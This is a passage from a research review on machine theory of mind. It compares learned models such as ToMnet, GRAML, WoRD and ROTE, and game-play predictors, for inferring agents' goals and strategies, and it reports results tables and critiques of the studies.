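Despite the label "mental state", neither the design nor the training reserves any of the second network's numbers for a belief or a desire. If someone scrambled those numbers by any reversible rule and added a step to the prediction network to unscramble them, the predictions would be the same. The vector may still contain information about beliefs, but checking this requires separate tests. As built, this version of ToMnet is a behaviour-only predictor, and the researchers left out the second network in the first two experiments below.

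### A prior over agents

ToMnet has to predict agents that were not in its training data, using only a few episodes of their behaviour. Rabinowitz and his co-authors treat this as meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each training example, the network receives some past behaviour of one agent and makes a prediction about the same agent in a different setting. To do well across thousands of examples, it has to learn both what the agents have in common and how to tell them apart quickly.

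After training, ToMnet's weights stay fixed. They act as a prior, since they determine what ToMnet predicts about an agent it has never observed. The character vector is different for each agent and changes as ToMnet observes more episodes, so it acts like a posterior.

The researchers first tested this comparison on agents simple enough for the exact Bayesian answer to be known. Each agent had five possible actions (four moves and staying put) and chose among them with the same probabilities wherever it was. A parameter α controlled how varied an agent's behaviour was. At α = 0.01, a typical agent nearly always repeated one action, while at α = 3 it mixed them. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents for each value of α. Each network received between zero and ten single actions by an agent and then predicted that agent's first action in a new grid.

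If an observer has seen n actions, k of which were "left", the exact probability that the next one is "left" is

P(left) = (k + α) / (n + 5α).

| Kind of agent | Before any observation | After one "left" | After five "lefts" in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always repeats (α = 0.01) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mixes its actions (α = 3) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

ToMnet came close to the exact probabilities without anyone giving it the formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't find this surprising, because earlier work had shown that neural networks can learn to approximate Bayesian inference.

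In the same experiment, a ToMnet trained on one kind of agent predicted other kinds less well, and its errors were about as large as those of an exact Bayesian observer with the same mistaken prior. For instance, after seeing a single "left", an observer that expects repetitive agents gives a probability of 0.96 that the next move is also "left", but the correct probability for a mixing agent is 0.25.

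Training on both kinds together largely solved this problem. The network then had to infer both the kind of agent and the actions that agent favoured. If an exact observer starts with a probability of 0.50 for each kind, seeing the same action twice raises the probability of a repetitive agent to 0.79, and seeing two different actions lowers it to 0.05.

### Agents with goals

The second experiment used agents that planned. Each 11 by 11 grid had randomly placed walls and four objects. An agent typically got nearly all its reward from one of the objects, received a small penalty for each move, and followed an optimal policy. ToMnet watched an agent in one grid and then made predictions about it in another with different walls and object positions. Its predictions of the next move, the final object and the route broadly matched what the agents did. However, the researchers mostly show this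 with examples and do not compare ToMnet with inverse planning on the same task.

In a harder version, ToMnet was given only one step from each of zero to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more steps, but were better than chance even with none. For example, it gave high probabilities to moves away from corners, and predicted that an agent walled in with one object would take that object. An optimal agent does so even if it prefers another object, because every further move carries a penalty. An inverse planner would derive this behaviour from the penalty, whereas ToMnet learned it from many agents that had behaved this way.

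The researchers then heavily penalised a fifth of the agents for moving, so those agents usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had taken a long route to the orange object in its one past episode, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in the new grid. An agent that had taken a short route to a green object might prefer green or might only be avoiding the penalty for moving. In the researchers' example, ToMnet mostly predicted that such an agent would go to the nearest object.

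### Agents that are themselves neural networks

In the third experiment, the agents were also neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Each agent had to reach a marked square and then its preferred object. One kind was blind and received only its last action and reward as input. A second could see the 5 by 5 area around it but had no memory. The third had both sight and memory.

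The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. Each set was somewhat less varied than 120 separately trained agents would be, because it came from only ten separately trained networks of each kind. The researchers made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects, so that an agent that had learned to seek blue would seek pink. The test agents had the same three designs and the same task as the training agents.

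The table shows how much each part of ToMnet contributed to predictions about the test agents. The middle column gives the average log score for the next action, converted back into a probability as in the earlier example of the two exits. Choosing among the five actions at random would score 0.20. The last column gives the error in predicting which objects the agent would consume.

| Information used | Probability given to the next action | Error for objects |
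|---|---|---|
| Current state of the maze only | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| With the current episode | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| With past episodes | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Past episodes account for most of the improvement in predicting the object, which makes sense because an agent's preference stays the same from one maze to the next. Once past episodes are available, the current episode adds little to that prediction, but it still helps predict the next action. When the researchers gave the full ToMnet other agents' character vectors, the probability it assigned to the next action dropped to 0.18, slightly worse than random guessing. With the correct vectors, it scored 0.49 on the agents it had trained on and almost the same on new agents of a familiar kind.

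### What the character vectors contained

In the experiment with planners, each character vector had only two numbers. When the researchers plotted the vectors as points, agents with the same favourite object clustered together, even when ToMnet had trained only on predicting the next action. ToMnet had therefore separated agents by goal, though the researchers had not set aside any of its variables to represent goals.

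The vectors for the reinforcement-learning agents needed eight numbers, and at first the researchers could see little structure in them. They then added a penalty for the amount of information in each vector, which pushed the network to keep only what it needed. Two of the numbers now separated the three kinds of agent, two more separated agents by their preferred object, and the other four carried no information. Blind agents' vectors didn't indicate a preferred object, because these agents' behaviour can't show a preference.

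The researchers also discovered from the vectors that agents with sight but no memory fell into two groups. They compared ToMnet's predictions for the groups and found that one explored by keeping a wall on its right and the other by keeping a wall on its left.

### Making the predictor depend on the agent

In ToMnet, the character vector is an input to a prediction network that is the same for every agent. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trait-ToM, in which another network uses the character vector to generate the weights of two layers in the prediction network. The prediction network therefore applies different weights to the current behaviour of agents with different character vectors, even when they are in the same position.

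One experiment tested the idea in a world of coloured keys and doors, where an agent had to find the key and then the door of its favourite colour. Some agents searched at random, while others guessed where an object was, went to look and then guessed again. These two search strategies, four favourite colours and four sizes of visual field gave 32 types of agent. The observer saw three past episodes of each agent and predicted its next action and its current intention, which could be to find, go to or pick up an object.

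Trait-ToM trains on the agents' intentions at every step and their favourite colours as well as their recorded trajectories, and it has separate outputs for intentions and colours. It therefore doesn't learn from behaviour alone, and neither does the version of ToMnet that the researchers trained for comparison. The table shows how often the two networks identified the intention correctly. In the "one kind at a time" conditions, each network trained on agents with one combination of search method and visual field, then moved on to the next combination without returning to the earlier agents.

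| Training | Random searchers, ToMnet | Random searchers, Trait-ToM | Guess-and-check searchers, ToMnet | Guess-and-check searchers, Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 88% | 91% | 76% | 82% |
| One kind at a time, guess-and-check first | 53% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| One kind at a time, random first | 37% | 47% | 47% | 55% |

Trait-ToM does better in every column, although in the middle row the gap is no larger than the variation between training runs. Its advantage in predicting actions is smaller, about one percentage point with mixed training. This advantage comes mainly from moments when the agent turns, since both networks can predict a step straight ahead from the current path. The order of training matters much more than the choice of network. Both networks lose between 20 and 50 percentage points when they are trained on one kind of agent at a time, as a robot might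 be if it worked in one household and then another. Nguyen and colleagues compare Trait-ToM only with ToMnet, so their results don't show how it would compare with a planner.

### Habits and new goals

Many applications already have a list of possible goals, and the observer only has to choose one. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy for each goal on the list to imitate recordings of agents pursuing that goal. To recognise a goal, it measures how far each policy's actions are from the agent's over the observed steps. It returns the goal whose policy comes closest, but doesn't give calibrated probabilities.

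This approach can learn habits that inverse planning treats as noise. The researchers describe someone who leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or an office to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, an observer who assumes only that they walk efficiently can't tell which destination they're heading for, but an observer who has seen their earlier walks predicts the office, because their trips to the grocery start north.

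In a small simulated version with two goals, all three variants of GRAIL recognised every goal after seeing 20% of the path. The comparison method, GRAQL, had an F1 score between 0.3 and 0.5. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a score of 1 means perfect recognition. GRAQL stands in for a planner here because it learns an efficient policy for each goal by trial and error. Its low score probably exaggerates the problem for inverse planning, because its training had settled on going east first for both goals. A planner that allowed for every shortest route would recognise the grocery as soon as the agent went north.

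The next table covers a harder test with six goals. Half of the agents took the shortest path and half made needless turns before every action. "Cloning" trains a policy directly on the recorded actions. "Adversarial imitation" also trains the policy in the simulated world, while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings.

| Behaviour and share of path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
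|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Efficient, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Needless turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Cloning agents' behaviour clearly helps when they waste moves in a regular way, but it does worse than GRAQL when they are efficient. The sample is small, with seven training and three test recordings per goal, and the scores varied a good deal from task to task. The test agents also made the same kind of needless turns as the training agents, so the results don't show how well cloning works on agents with different habits.

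GRAIL has to train another policy whenever a goal joins the list. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, avoid this by training a network to judge whether two trajectories lead to the same goal. Two identical copies of the network each read one trajectory and turn it into a vector. The similarity of vectors v and w is

similarity = exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|), summed over their entries.

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and vectors whose entries differ by a total of 2 have a similarity of 0.14. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for pairs of trajectories with the same goal and towards 0 for other pairs. The training trajectories come from agents that the researchers train to reach a set of practice goals. After training, adding a new goal requires only one example trajectory. GRAML compares the observed agent's trajectory with the example for each goal and returns the goal whose example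 is most similar.

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments against GRAQL and DRACO, a related method for continuous movement. In the grid mazes, after the first half of a path, GRAML was right 44% of the time and GRAQL 51%. In a parking task, after 70% of the path, GRAML was right 76% of the time and a version of DRACO 54%. GRAML's main advantage was that it prepared for new goals faster. In every comparison, the other method had not finished preparing after two hours. GRAML needed 36 seconds in the parking task and 87 seconds with a robot arm when it generated its own examples, and no time when an expert supplied them.

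GRAML's accuracy is less impressive once the agent has almost arrived. With the entire path visible, it identified the correct goal 82% of the time in the grid mazes. Checking which goal the agent ended up next to should do better. Accuracy also fell as the number of candidate goals grew. Shamir and Mirsky warn that the network may fail to recognise goals in areas that its practice goals did not cover.

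### Keeping several goals open

Cars entering a roundabout follow the same curve whichever exit they will take. A good observer should spread its probability over the remaining exits until a car starts to leave. A network trained to predict the right exit tends to become confident in one exit too early, because training pushes it to put all its probability on the correct label, even when the path so far fits several exits.

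*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) uses a diffusion model to avoid this. Anschel and Keren train the model by adding random noise to a recorded trajectory in many small steps and teaching a network to remove the noise, given the destination's coordinates. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a plausible path to any destination.

WoRD recognises a goal by generating paths to each candidate. As it removes noise from a path, it also pulls the path towards the agent's observed positions so far. If the agent has passed to the left of an obstacle, a path to the goal on the right has to bend awkwardly to match those positions, and will usually fit them less well. Like inverse planning, WoRD then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates by how well their paths fit, but it generates the paths with a learned model instead of a planner.

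WoRD, GRAIL and GRAML all have an explicit list of goals and no variable for beliefs, so they resemble goal-only predictors more than ToMnet. A model that learns from trajectories can therefore still represent goals explicitly.

The researchers trained WoRD on simulated robots and on drone recordings of German traffic, using the places where recorded trips ended as the candidate goals. For the real traffic, they always tested at a location outside the training data. The table compares WoRD with three other methods. The first follows hand-specified rules of motion along a precomputed path to each goal, which makes it the closest to a planner. The second, a particle filter, uses similar rules but keeps many hypotheses about the agent's movement. The third, a classifier, is a neural network that goes directly from the agent's path to a probability for each goal. The Brier score is the squared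 error of the probabilities, summed over the goals, so lower is better. Giving four goals equal probabilities would score 0.75.

| Method | Cars: first guess correct | Cars: Brier score | Pedestrians: first guess correct | Pedestrians: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of motion | 53% | 0.42 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Particle filter | 63% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Classifier | 63% | 0.32 | 57% | 0.39 |
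| WoRD | 71% | 0.22 | 66% | 0.25 |

WoRD did best on both measures for real traffic. In the easiest simulation, where paths to different goals separate early, the classifier beat WoRD by 88% to 85%. Anschel and Keren also report that, at the roundabouts, WoRD gave a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong goal 14% of the time, and the classifier 48%. The paper defines these figures as shares of all moments, but they can't be, because the classifier's first guess was right at 63% of those moments and so wrong at only 37%. The Brier scores are safer evidence that WoRD is less overconfident.

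WoRD was also less confident when the true goal was missing from the list. In a simple simulation, it gave a wrong candidate a confidence of at least 0.9 in 3% of episodes, compared with 100% for the rules of motion. But its average confidence in its top choice was still 0.80, even though every choice was wrong.

WoRD's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points from the easiest simulation to the real pedestrians. The researchers attribute this to distribution shift: the test walkers moved differently from the agents in the training data. That may be part of the reason, but the pedestrians were evidently harder to predict in any case, since the accuracy of a simple rule based on distance and heading, which involves no training, also fell, from 64% to 27%.

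### Planning time and training data

Inverse planning does most of its computation after the agent starts to move. Gusmão and colleagues point out that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every problem, and that recognising goals through planning is no easier. For example, the optimal planner in Ramírez and Geffner's block puzzle took over twenty minutes per problem. WoRD updates its probabilities in 7 to 12 milliseconds. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) describes repeated calls to a planner as too slow for real-time use, but notes that most learned recognisers need an existing dataset instead.

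The amount of data a network needs depends on what varies between examples. Seven recordings per goal were enough for GRAIL because the maze and the agent's starting point never changed. ToMnet had to handle new agents in new mazes, and was trained on 32 million examples (two million batches of 16). *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison by Jara-Ettinger, one of the researchers behind the food-truck study, who noted that ToMnet needed all these examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

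Researchers often generate training trajectories with a planner. If the planner always returns the same one of several good plans, a network may learn that bias along with the task. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) proposes generating several plans instead.

The case for learned recognisers is stronger on speed than on accuracy. None of these studies compares a learned recogniser with a classical planner on the same trajectories. Like a planner, GRAQL and DRACO assume that agents are efficient, but they learn their policies from experience and can miss routes that a planner would find.

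The two approaches also differ in what they need when the environment changes. If the hospital moves its pharmacy to the other end of the corridor, an inverse planner needs only the new map. GRAIL would need new recordings of people walking to the pharmacy, while GRAML would need only one recording, provided its training had covered that end of the building. WoRD would need only the pharmacy's new coordinates. But WoRD doesn't take a map as input, so if builders put a wall across the corridor, it could keep generating paths through the wall until someone retrained it.

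## How are strategies predicted?

A night guard walks along a hospital corridor to the east door, then back to the west door, and repeats this all night. An observer who tries to infer the guard's destination gets a different answer every few minutes, but the guard's strategy of walking back and forth between the doors stays the same.

A strategy maps a history to an action, and it needn't aim at any end state. In the middle of the corridor, the guard goes east half of the time and west the other half. An observer who considers only the guard's position will be right 50% of the time, but one who remembers which door the guard visited last can be right every time. The usual formula for inverse planning leaves out this information because it assumes that each action depends only on the goal and the current state. A programmer could add the last door to the planner's description of the state,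 but would have to know in advance that it mattered.

Some strategies determine which goals an agent pursues. For example, a rescue worker's rule for which casualties to treat first sets the order in which the worker visits them, so an observer who knows the rule can predict the next destination before the worker sets off.

### Moves in unfamiliar games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. When two people play this many times, an observer has only their past moves to work with, without a map or destination.

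A player who follows a pattern will lose to an opponent who notices it. The only stable outcome is for both players to choose at random, picking heads half of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. Game theorists call a strategy of choosing at random a "mixed strategy". A player who follows this one is as unpredictable as the walker who tosses a coin at the junction, but real people tend to fall into patterns.

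Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, tested whether a network could predict people's moves in games that were not in its training data. They used data from an earlier experiment with twelve games, each with two moves per player and only a mixed equilibrium. Each group of eight people had played one game for 200 rounds, which produced about 155,000 moves to predict. To predict the moves in each game, they trained a network on the other eleven. Its input was both players' moves in the previous 20 rounds, with no information about payoffs.

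The best network was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors at every point in a sequence. It predicted 79.5% of moves correctly, and its average log score corresponds to a probability of 0.66 for the move the player made. A player who chose the best reply to its predictions in every round would have earned 87.5% of the maximum possible with perfect foresight. Replying in the same way to the best fixed prediction, which gives the same probabilities in every round, would have earned 78.3%.

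Much of this accuracy comes from the fact that players often repeat their last move. A rule that always predicts a repeat did about as well as another network, which was right 74.5% of the time, so the best network beat this rule by only about five percentage points.

The network also beat two established models of how people learn in games, reinforcement learning and fictitious play. Reinforcement learning makes a move more likely after it has brought a high reward. Fictitious play estimates the opponent's habits from past rounds and favours the best reply to them, so it gives the player something like a belief. Both models adjust their predictions gradually, so they would miss a player who alternated between heads and tails.

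Kolumbus and Noti then gave some of the networks the payoffs too. This helped when the networks were given only a few past rounds. With more than eleven rounds, the networks given only moves did slightly better. The players were presumably still responding to the payoffs, but their recent moves already reflected this. The result applies only to a narrow family of games, because every "new" game had the same number of players and moves and the same type of equilibrium as the games in the training data.

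### People trying to be unpredictable

In *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022) studied a card game in which random play is harder to work out. A red player and a black player each choose a king, 1, 2 or 3. Red wins if both choose kings or if they choose different numbers, and black wins otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the king 40% of the time and each number 20% of the time, and red wins 40% of rounds. Students on an online course played 30 rounds with a partner of their choice and submitted the results, which provided complete records from 2,589 pairs. They played unsupervised and without prize money, so conditions were looser than in a laboratory.

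On average, people played close to the equilibrium, but they repeated their choices less often than they would have by choosing at random each round. Red players chose 3 in 19.8% of rounds overall, but in only 14.8% of rounds right after they had played a 3.

The researchers compared several models by how well they predicted pairs left out of the training data. The best was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes the rounds one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. The leading behavioural model, experience-weighted attraction, gives each card a score that rises when the card wins. The model can also raise the score of a card that would have won if played, so it combines reinforcement learning with learning about the opponent. A simpler model uses only whether the player chose the same card in any of the last four rounds.

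In the table, a model that always predicts the average card frequencies scores 0% and the LSTM scores 100%. The last two columns come from games the researchers later collected from more than 200 further pairs as an extra check.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Red | Black | Red, later pairs | Black, later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience-weighted attraction | 8 | 28% | 20% | 19% | −5% |
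| Same card in the last four rounds | 11 | 29% | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Improved behavioural model | 110–126 | 96% | 93% | 87% | 76% |
| LSTM | 5,500–11,200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of a small improvement. Guessing evenly among the four cards would score 0.250. For red players, the average log score converts to a probability of 0.257 for the average frequencies and 0.264 for the LSTM, so people trying to be unpredictable mostly succeeded.

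A small gain in probability can still win games. Black players lost 41.9% of rounds, but would have lost 30.8% if they had played the best reply to the LSTM's prediction in any one round. More than half of that improvement requires no sequence model. A black king loses only to a red king, which red players chose 35% of the time, so playing the king in a given round would have cut losses to 35%. These figures assume that the opponent doesn't react, but red players would soon play more kings against a black player who kept playing them.

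The LSTM outperformed the behavioural models only when it had enough training data. With fewer than 200 training pairs, which is typical of a laboratory study, it did worse, and with 400 it did slightly better. The behavioural models stopped improving at about 400 pairs, while the LSTM was still improving at 2,000. A researcher with a data set of typical laboratory size could easily have concluded that the existing models already captured everything that could be predicted.

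Hirasawa and colleagues then used the machine-learning results to build the improved behavioural model in the table. The LSTM's thousands of weights are hard to interpret, so they examined which features of past play simpler learned models relied on. The most important feature was whether a player had chosen, or avoided, the same card for several rounds in a row. Adding this to experience-weighted attraction raised its score from 28% to 83% for red players and from 20% to 75% for black players. The scores rose to 87% and 85% when the model also allowed players to notice such runs in their opponent's choices, and rose again to the scores in the table when it counted longer runs.

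The improved model needs far less data than the LSTM, and its parts are easy to interpret. It falls further behind on the later pairs, perhaps because the researchers designed it after seeing how models performed on the original ones. It also doesn't capture everything the LSTM learned, since the part of the LSTM's predictions that it couldn't account for still had some predictive value.

Kolumbus and Noti had also tried an LSTM, which was their weakest network. The best type of network for predicting strategies evidently depends on the game and the data.

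### Games that people play once

When someone plays a game only once, an observer has no past moves to learn from and must predict their choice from the payoffs. A strategy here is a rule that maps a game to a choice. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 such choices from 4,900 people. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. Each participant played 20 of them, with a new partner each time and no feedback. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each option in a game, so the study doesn't measure how well they predict a particular person's choices.

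The scale again runs from random choice at 0% to a neural network at 100%. Nash equilibrium, which assumes that players work out each other's best choices and never make a mistake, scored only 22%.

Behavioural models relax these assumptions. Suppose option A pays a player 30 or 10, depending on whether the opponent chooses C or D, and option B pays 12 or 20. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random will prefer A, which pays 20 on average against 16 for B. But if D always pays the opponent more than C, a player who thinks one step further will expect D and choose B. Economists call these level-1 and level-2 reasoning. The models also allow for mistakes with

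P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (expected value of A − expected value of B))).

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with η in place of β. A model that combined level-1 reasoning, this rule and a dislike of risk scored 82%.

Zhu and colleagues then let a neural network set some of the model's parameters separately for each game. The score rose to 96% when the model always used level-2 reasoning but had a different η for each game and a separate value for how reliable the player expects the opponent to be. Letting the depth of reasoning vary too raised the score only to 97%. Most of the fixed model's shortfall therefore came from differences between games in how reliably people choose. Lerner's proposal to let β vary from state to state rests on the same idea, which this large body of human data supports.

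The researchers link this reliability to how complex a game is, which they measured with an index built from features such as the number of equilibria and the spread of the payoffs. People took longer to answer in games that scored higher on the index, but the correlation was weak (0.21 in the main experiment and 0.23 in a follow-up).

### Predicting by writing programs

A learned network usually needs many examples to predict a strategy. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works from about twenty actions by one agent. The method, ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"), represents the agent's strategy as a short computer program.

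The programs resemble finite-state machines, which have a small set of internal states and rules for switching between them. Video games often control minor characters this way. The night guard's program would have two states, "going east" and "going west", and would switch whenever the guard reached a door. The internal state gives the program a memory, which a rule based only on position lacks.

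ROTE makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A language model receives the agent's recorded situations and actions and writes up to 30 Python programs that might have produced them. The instructions ask for short programs that always choose the same action in the same circumstances.
2. Each program receives a prior probability, which is the probability the language model gave to its text. Longer programs tend to have lower priors, because each extra piece of text multiplies in another number below one.
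3. Bayes' rule adjusts the weights according to how well each program fits the actions. ROTE can also discard programs that fit very badly and ask the language model for replacements.
4. The computer runs the remaining programs from the current situation, and they vote on the next action in proportion to their weights.

The third step has the same form as inverse planning, with a program in place of the goal:

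P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | program, history), multiplied over all the steps so far.

A program outputs a single action at each step. To allow for mistakes, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. It uses no planner unless a program contains one.

Suppose an agent on a grid has six possible actions (four moves, staying put and handling a block) and ε is 0.1. The named action has a probability of 0.9, and each of the other five has 0.02. The agent is walking west towards a blue block that lies against the wall. One program makes it walk west until it reaches the wall and then walk east. The other makes it walk to the blue block and stay there. If the two start with equal weights, every step west leaves them equal, because both programs name it. At the wall they disagree for the first time. If the agent turns back east, the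 weight of the patrol program becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) = 0.98,

and the weight of the other falls to 0.02. An action that neither program named, such as a step north, would have left them equal.

One disagreement matters so much because the assumed noise is low. With ε at 0.3, the same step would give the patrol program a weight of 0.92. The weights are also relative to the other programs the language model has written, so if all of them are wrong, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the weight.

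ROTE is a behaviour-only predictor by the grades used earlier, although individual programs can refer to goals, for example by searching for the shortest path to the nearest green block. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, inferring such a program may amount to inferring beliefs.

### How well the programs predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. Construction is a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where the agent can see everything. The researchers wrote ten scripts for its agents. Most were routines, such as patrolling the outer wall or sweeping the grid in a snake-like path, but a few were directed at goals, such as carrying a green block to a corner. ROTE was given about 20 steps of behaviour and then predicted the next step and the ten after it. Partnr simulates a household in which a robot controlled by a language model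 does chores but can't see every room. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the robot would use next, such as "navigate" or "pick", but not which object it would pick up.

The researchers compared ROTE with three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning, which one version of GRAIL also uses. The second prompted a language model for the next action. The third, AutoToM, uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, then applies inverse planning. The table shows the best accuracy of the methods that used a language model. The figures for Construction cover the longer predictions, and the last column gives the accuracy of choosing uniformly at random among the available actions.

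| Agents | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, scripted agents | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Construction, people | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Partnr, robot | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three tests. Its best results are slightly inflated because it had more settings to choose from than the other methods, but this effect is too small to explain the gaps.

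The comparison with AutoToM doesn't show that modelling beliefs and goals is a poor way to predict such agents. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly zero in every test, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it was failing to produce usable answers. All three language models were also small ones from 2024, far weaker than current models, so the table is limited evidence about any of the methods.

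A program such as "walk west until you reach a wall, then walk east" can work on a new map because it contains no coordinates. To test this, the researchers gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour on one grid, then moved the agent to a different grid and had ROTE predict its next ten actions without adjusting the programs or their weights. ROTE was less accurate than on the original grid but still clearly more accurate than the other methods. The test changed only the layout and didn't include agents that adopt a new routine in a new place.

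Programs also speed up long predictions. ROTE is slower than behaviour cloning for a single step because it must first write the candidate programs. After that, it only runs them, whereas the other methods based on language models must generate new text for every step. By 30 predictions, ROTE was many times faster than those methods.

ROTE probably benefits somewhat from repetition in agents' behaviour, such as patrolling. Jha and colleagues found that ROTE's accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with how often an agent repeated actions and 0.30 with how often it returned to earlier situations. They call both correlations extremely low, which is fair for 0.06 but not for 0.30.

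### Compared with human observers

To obtain human behaviour, the researchers described the ten tasks to ten people, who acted out their own interpretation of each one in Construction without seeing the code. Another 25 people then watched 20 steps by one of these players and predicted the next five. The researchers used the same procedure to measure how well people predict the scripted agents.

Overall, ROTE predicted both human players and scripted agents about as accurately as the human observers did. For scripted agents, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.31 for the next step and 0.17 for longer predictions), but with so few observers, humans could still have had a modest advantage. However, the comparison was harder for ROTE, because the human observers had seen three extra trajectories by the same agent beforehand and their longer predictions covered five steps,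 while ROTE's covered ten.

ROTE and people were similarly accurate on average, but differed greatly on individual tasks. ROTE was more accurate on simple repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down" or walking in an L-shape. People were much more accurate on a goal-directed task, moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on a clockwise patrol, which is as repetitive as the routines ROTE predicted better. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between routines and goals doesn't explain all of the variation. Part of it may come from which behaviours the language model could describe. In one published example, it described a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

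### Scripts instead of mental states

Drawing on recent work in cognitive science, Jha and colleagues argue that people often treat others as following a script, without attributing beliefs or goals to them. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing only needs to know what people do at crossings, not where the pedestrian is going or what they think. Jha and colleagues base ROTE on this claim.

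The example is convincing for cases like the man who always opens doors, whose behaviour an observer can predict without knowing his reasons. But ROTE's results are weak evidence that people predict behaviour this way. Its average accuracy was similar to theirs, but it succeeded and failed on different tasks, which suggests that people were doing something else at least part of the time. People did better with the pink blocks, as one would expect if they had inferred a goal. The human players were also acting out short instructions, so their behaviour was more script-like than most human behaviour. The researchers say they have not yet tested whether ROTE's programs match how people reason about others.

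The researchers examined how script-like the programs should be. In the loosest version of ROTE, the language model writes code freely, with only a suggestion that the agent is a finite-state machine. In the strictest, it must first list the agent's states and the rules for switching between them, then turn the list into code. The strictest version predicted scripted agents in Construction about as well as the loosest, but the researchers report that it did significantly worse in Partnr. They suggest that a rigid script can't handle the surprises an agent meets when it can't see the whole house, and that inverse planning might suit such settings better.

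The evidence for this is mixed. With the language model used for the main results, accuracy in Partnr fell from 54% in the loose version to 44% in the strict one. With another model, it rose from 44% to 51%, but the margins of error were wide enough that the rise could be due to chance. The drawback of strict scripts may therefore depend partly on how well a particular language model writes them. The strict version sometimes gave agents abilities they didn't have, such as a state for recharging.

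ROTE's programs are also a poor fit for the card players. ROTE uses programs that name one action at a time, and it treats every other action as an equally likely error. But a player who chooses the king 40% of the time and each number 20% of the time isn't making errors, and that strategy is best described by a set of probabilities. A program could produce these probabilities if the language model could include random choices in it and the scoring rule accounted for them. In its current form, ROTE suits agents whose next move follows from a definite rule. The models of repeated games are a better fit for players who try to avoid following such a rule.

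## Can language models infer goals from observed actions?

ROTE uses a language model to write programs that might explain what an agent did, while other researchers use language models to infer the agent's goal directly. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of that text describes what people do and why, so the model may have learned that someone who fills a kettle probably wants a hot drink.

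Some researchers give a language model a record of actions and ask it for the goal or the next action. Others use it to supply parts of an inverse planner, such as the candidate goals, a description of the world or the probability of each action, then combine these parts with Bayes' rule.

### Asking the model for the goal

In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models on four standard sets of planning problems. In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks. In Driverlog, drivers deliver packages by truck. In Dock-Worker Robots, robots move cargo, and a full plan takes about 52 actions. Campus is much smaller, with short plans and only two candidate goals.

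Each model received a formal description of what every action requires and changes, along with the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score every candidate, return the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

The researchers compared the models with landmark counting, which scores each goal by the fraction of its essential steps that the observer has seen and returns whichever goals score highest. If the observer has seen four of a goal's ten essential steps, the goal scores 0.4. The true goal's score never falls as the observer sees more actions, so accuracy tends to rise steadily.

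The table shows accuracy across all four sets of problems, with precision, which penalises returning extra goals, in brackets.

| Actions seen | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (39%) | 67% (28%) | 47% (15%) | 44% (16%) |
| 30% | 59% (54%) | 69% (41%) | 37% (22%) | 32% (17%) |
| 50% | 69% (64%) | 77% (54%) | 45% (32%) | 36% (23%) |
| 100% | 99% (89%) | 97% (94%) | 79% (66%) | 45% (32%) |

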